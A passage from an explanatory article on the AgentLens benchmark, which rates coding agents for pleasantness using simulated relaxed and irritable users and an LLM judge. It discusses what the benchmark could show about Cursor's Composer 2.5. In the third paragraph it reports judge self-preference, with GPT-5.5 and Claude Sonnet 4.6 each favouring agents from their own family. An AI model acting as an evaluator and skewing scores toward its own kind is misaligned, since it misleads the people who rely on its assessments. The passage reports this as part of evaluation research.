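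*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to Cursor's phrase "more pleasant to collaborate with". It scores pleasantness, which covers clarity, accuracy, conciseness, helpfulness and whether the session feels productive. The study ran 16 programming scenarios, drawn partly from interviews with developers about their recent work, with two simulated users each, one relaxed and one irritable. A language model then reviewed the whole session and cited evidence for its scores. Composer 2.5 was not among the models tested.

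The results confirm that a model can pass more checks than another and still be less pleasant to work with. In the researchers' harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the automatic checks in 87.5% of sessions and scored 66 for pleasantness, while GPT-5.5 passed 75% and scored 80. The harness also affected the pleasantness score. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58 in Claude Code but 47 in the researchers' harness. An improvement in Composer 2.5's manner could likewise come partly from Cursor's instructions to the model.

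Pleasantness was also the score most affected by the judge's bias. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same pairs of sessions, in which those two models were the agents. In 11 of the comparisons on pleasantness, both judges preferred the agent from their own family, and they never both preferred the agent from the other's. The researchers work for Explyt, which makes one of the two harnesses they tested. They have not yet formally checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

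This bias would matter less in a comparison of Composer 2 with Composer 2.5, because neither belongs to the same model family as a GPT or Claude judge. The benchmark is open source and accepts other command-line agents, so outsiders could run it on Composer 2.5 through Cursor's own tool. For the comparison, they would also need access to Composer 2 and would have to use the same harness for both models.
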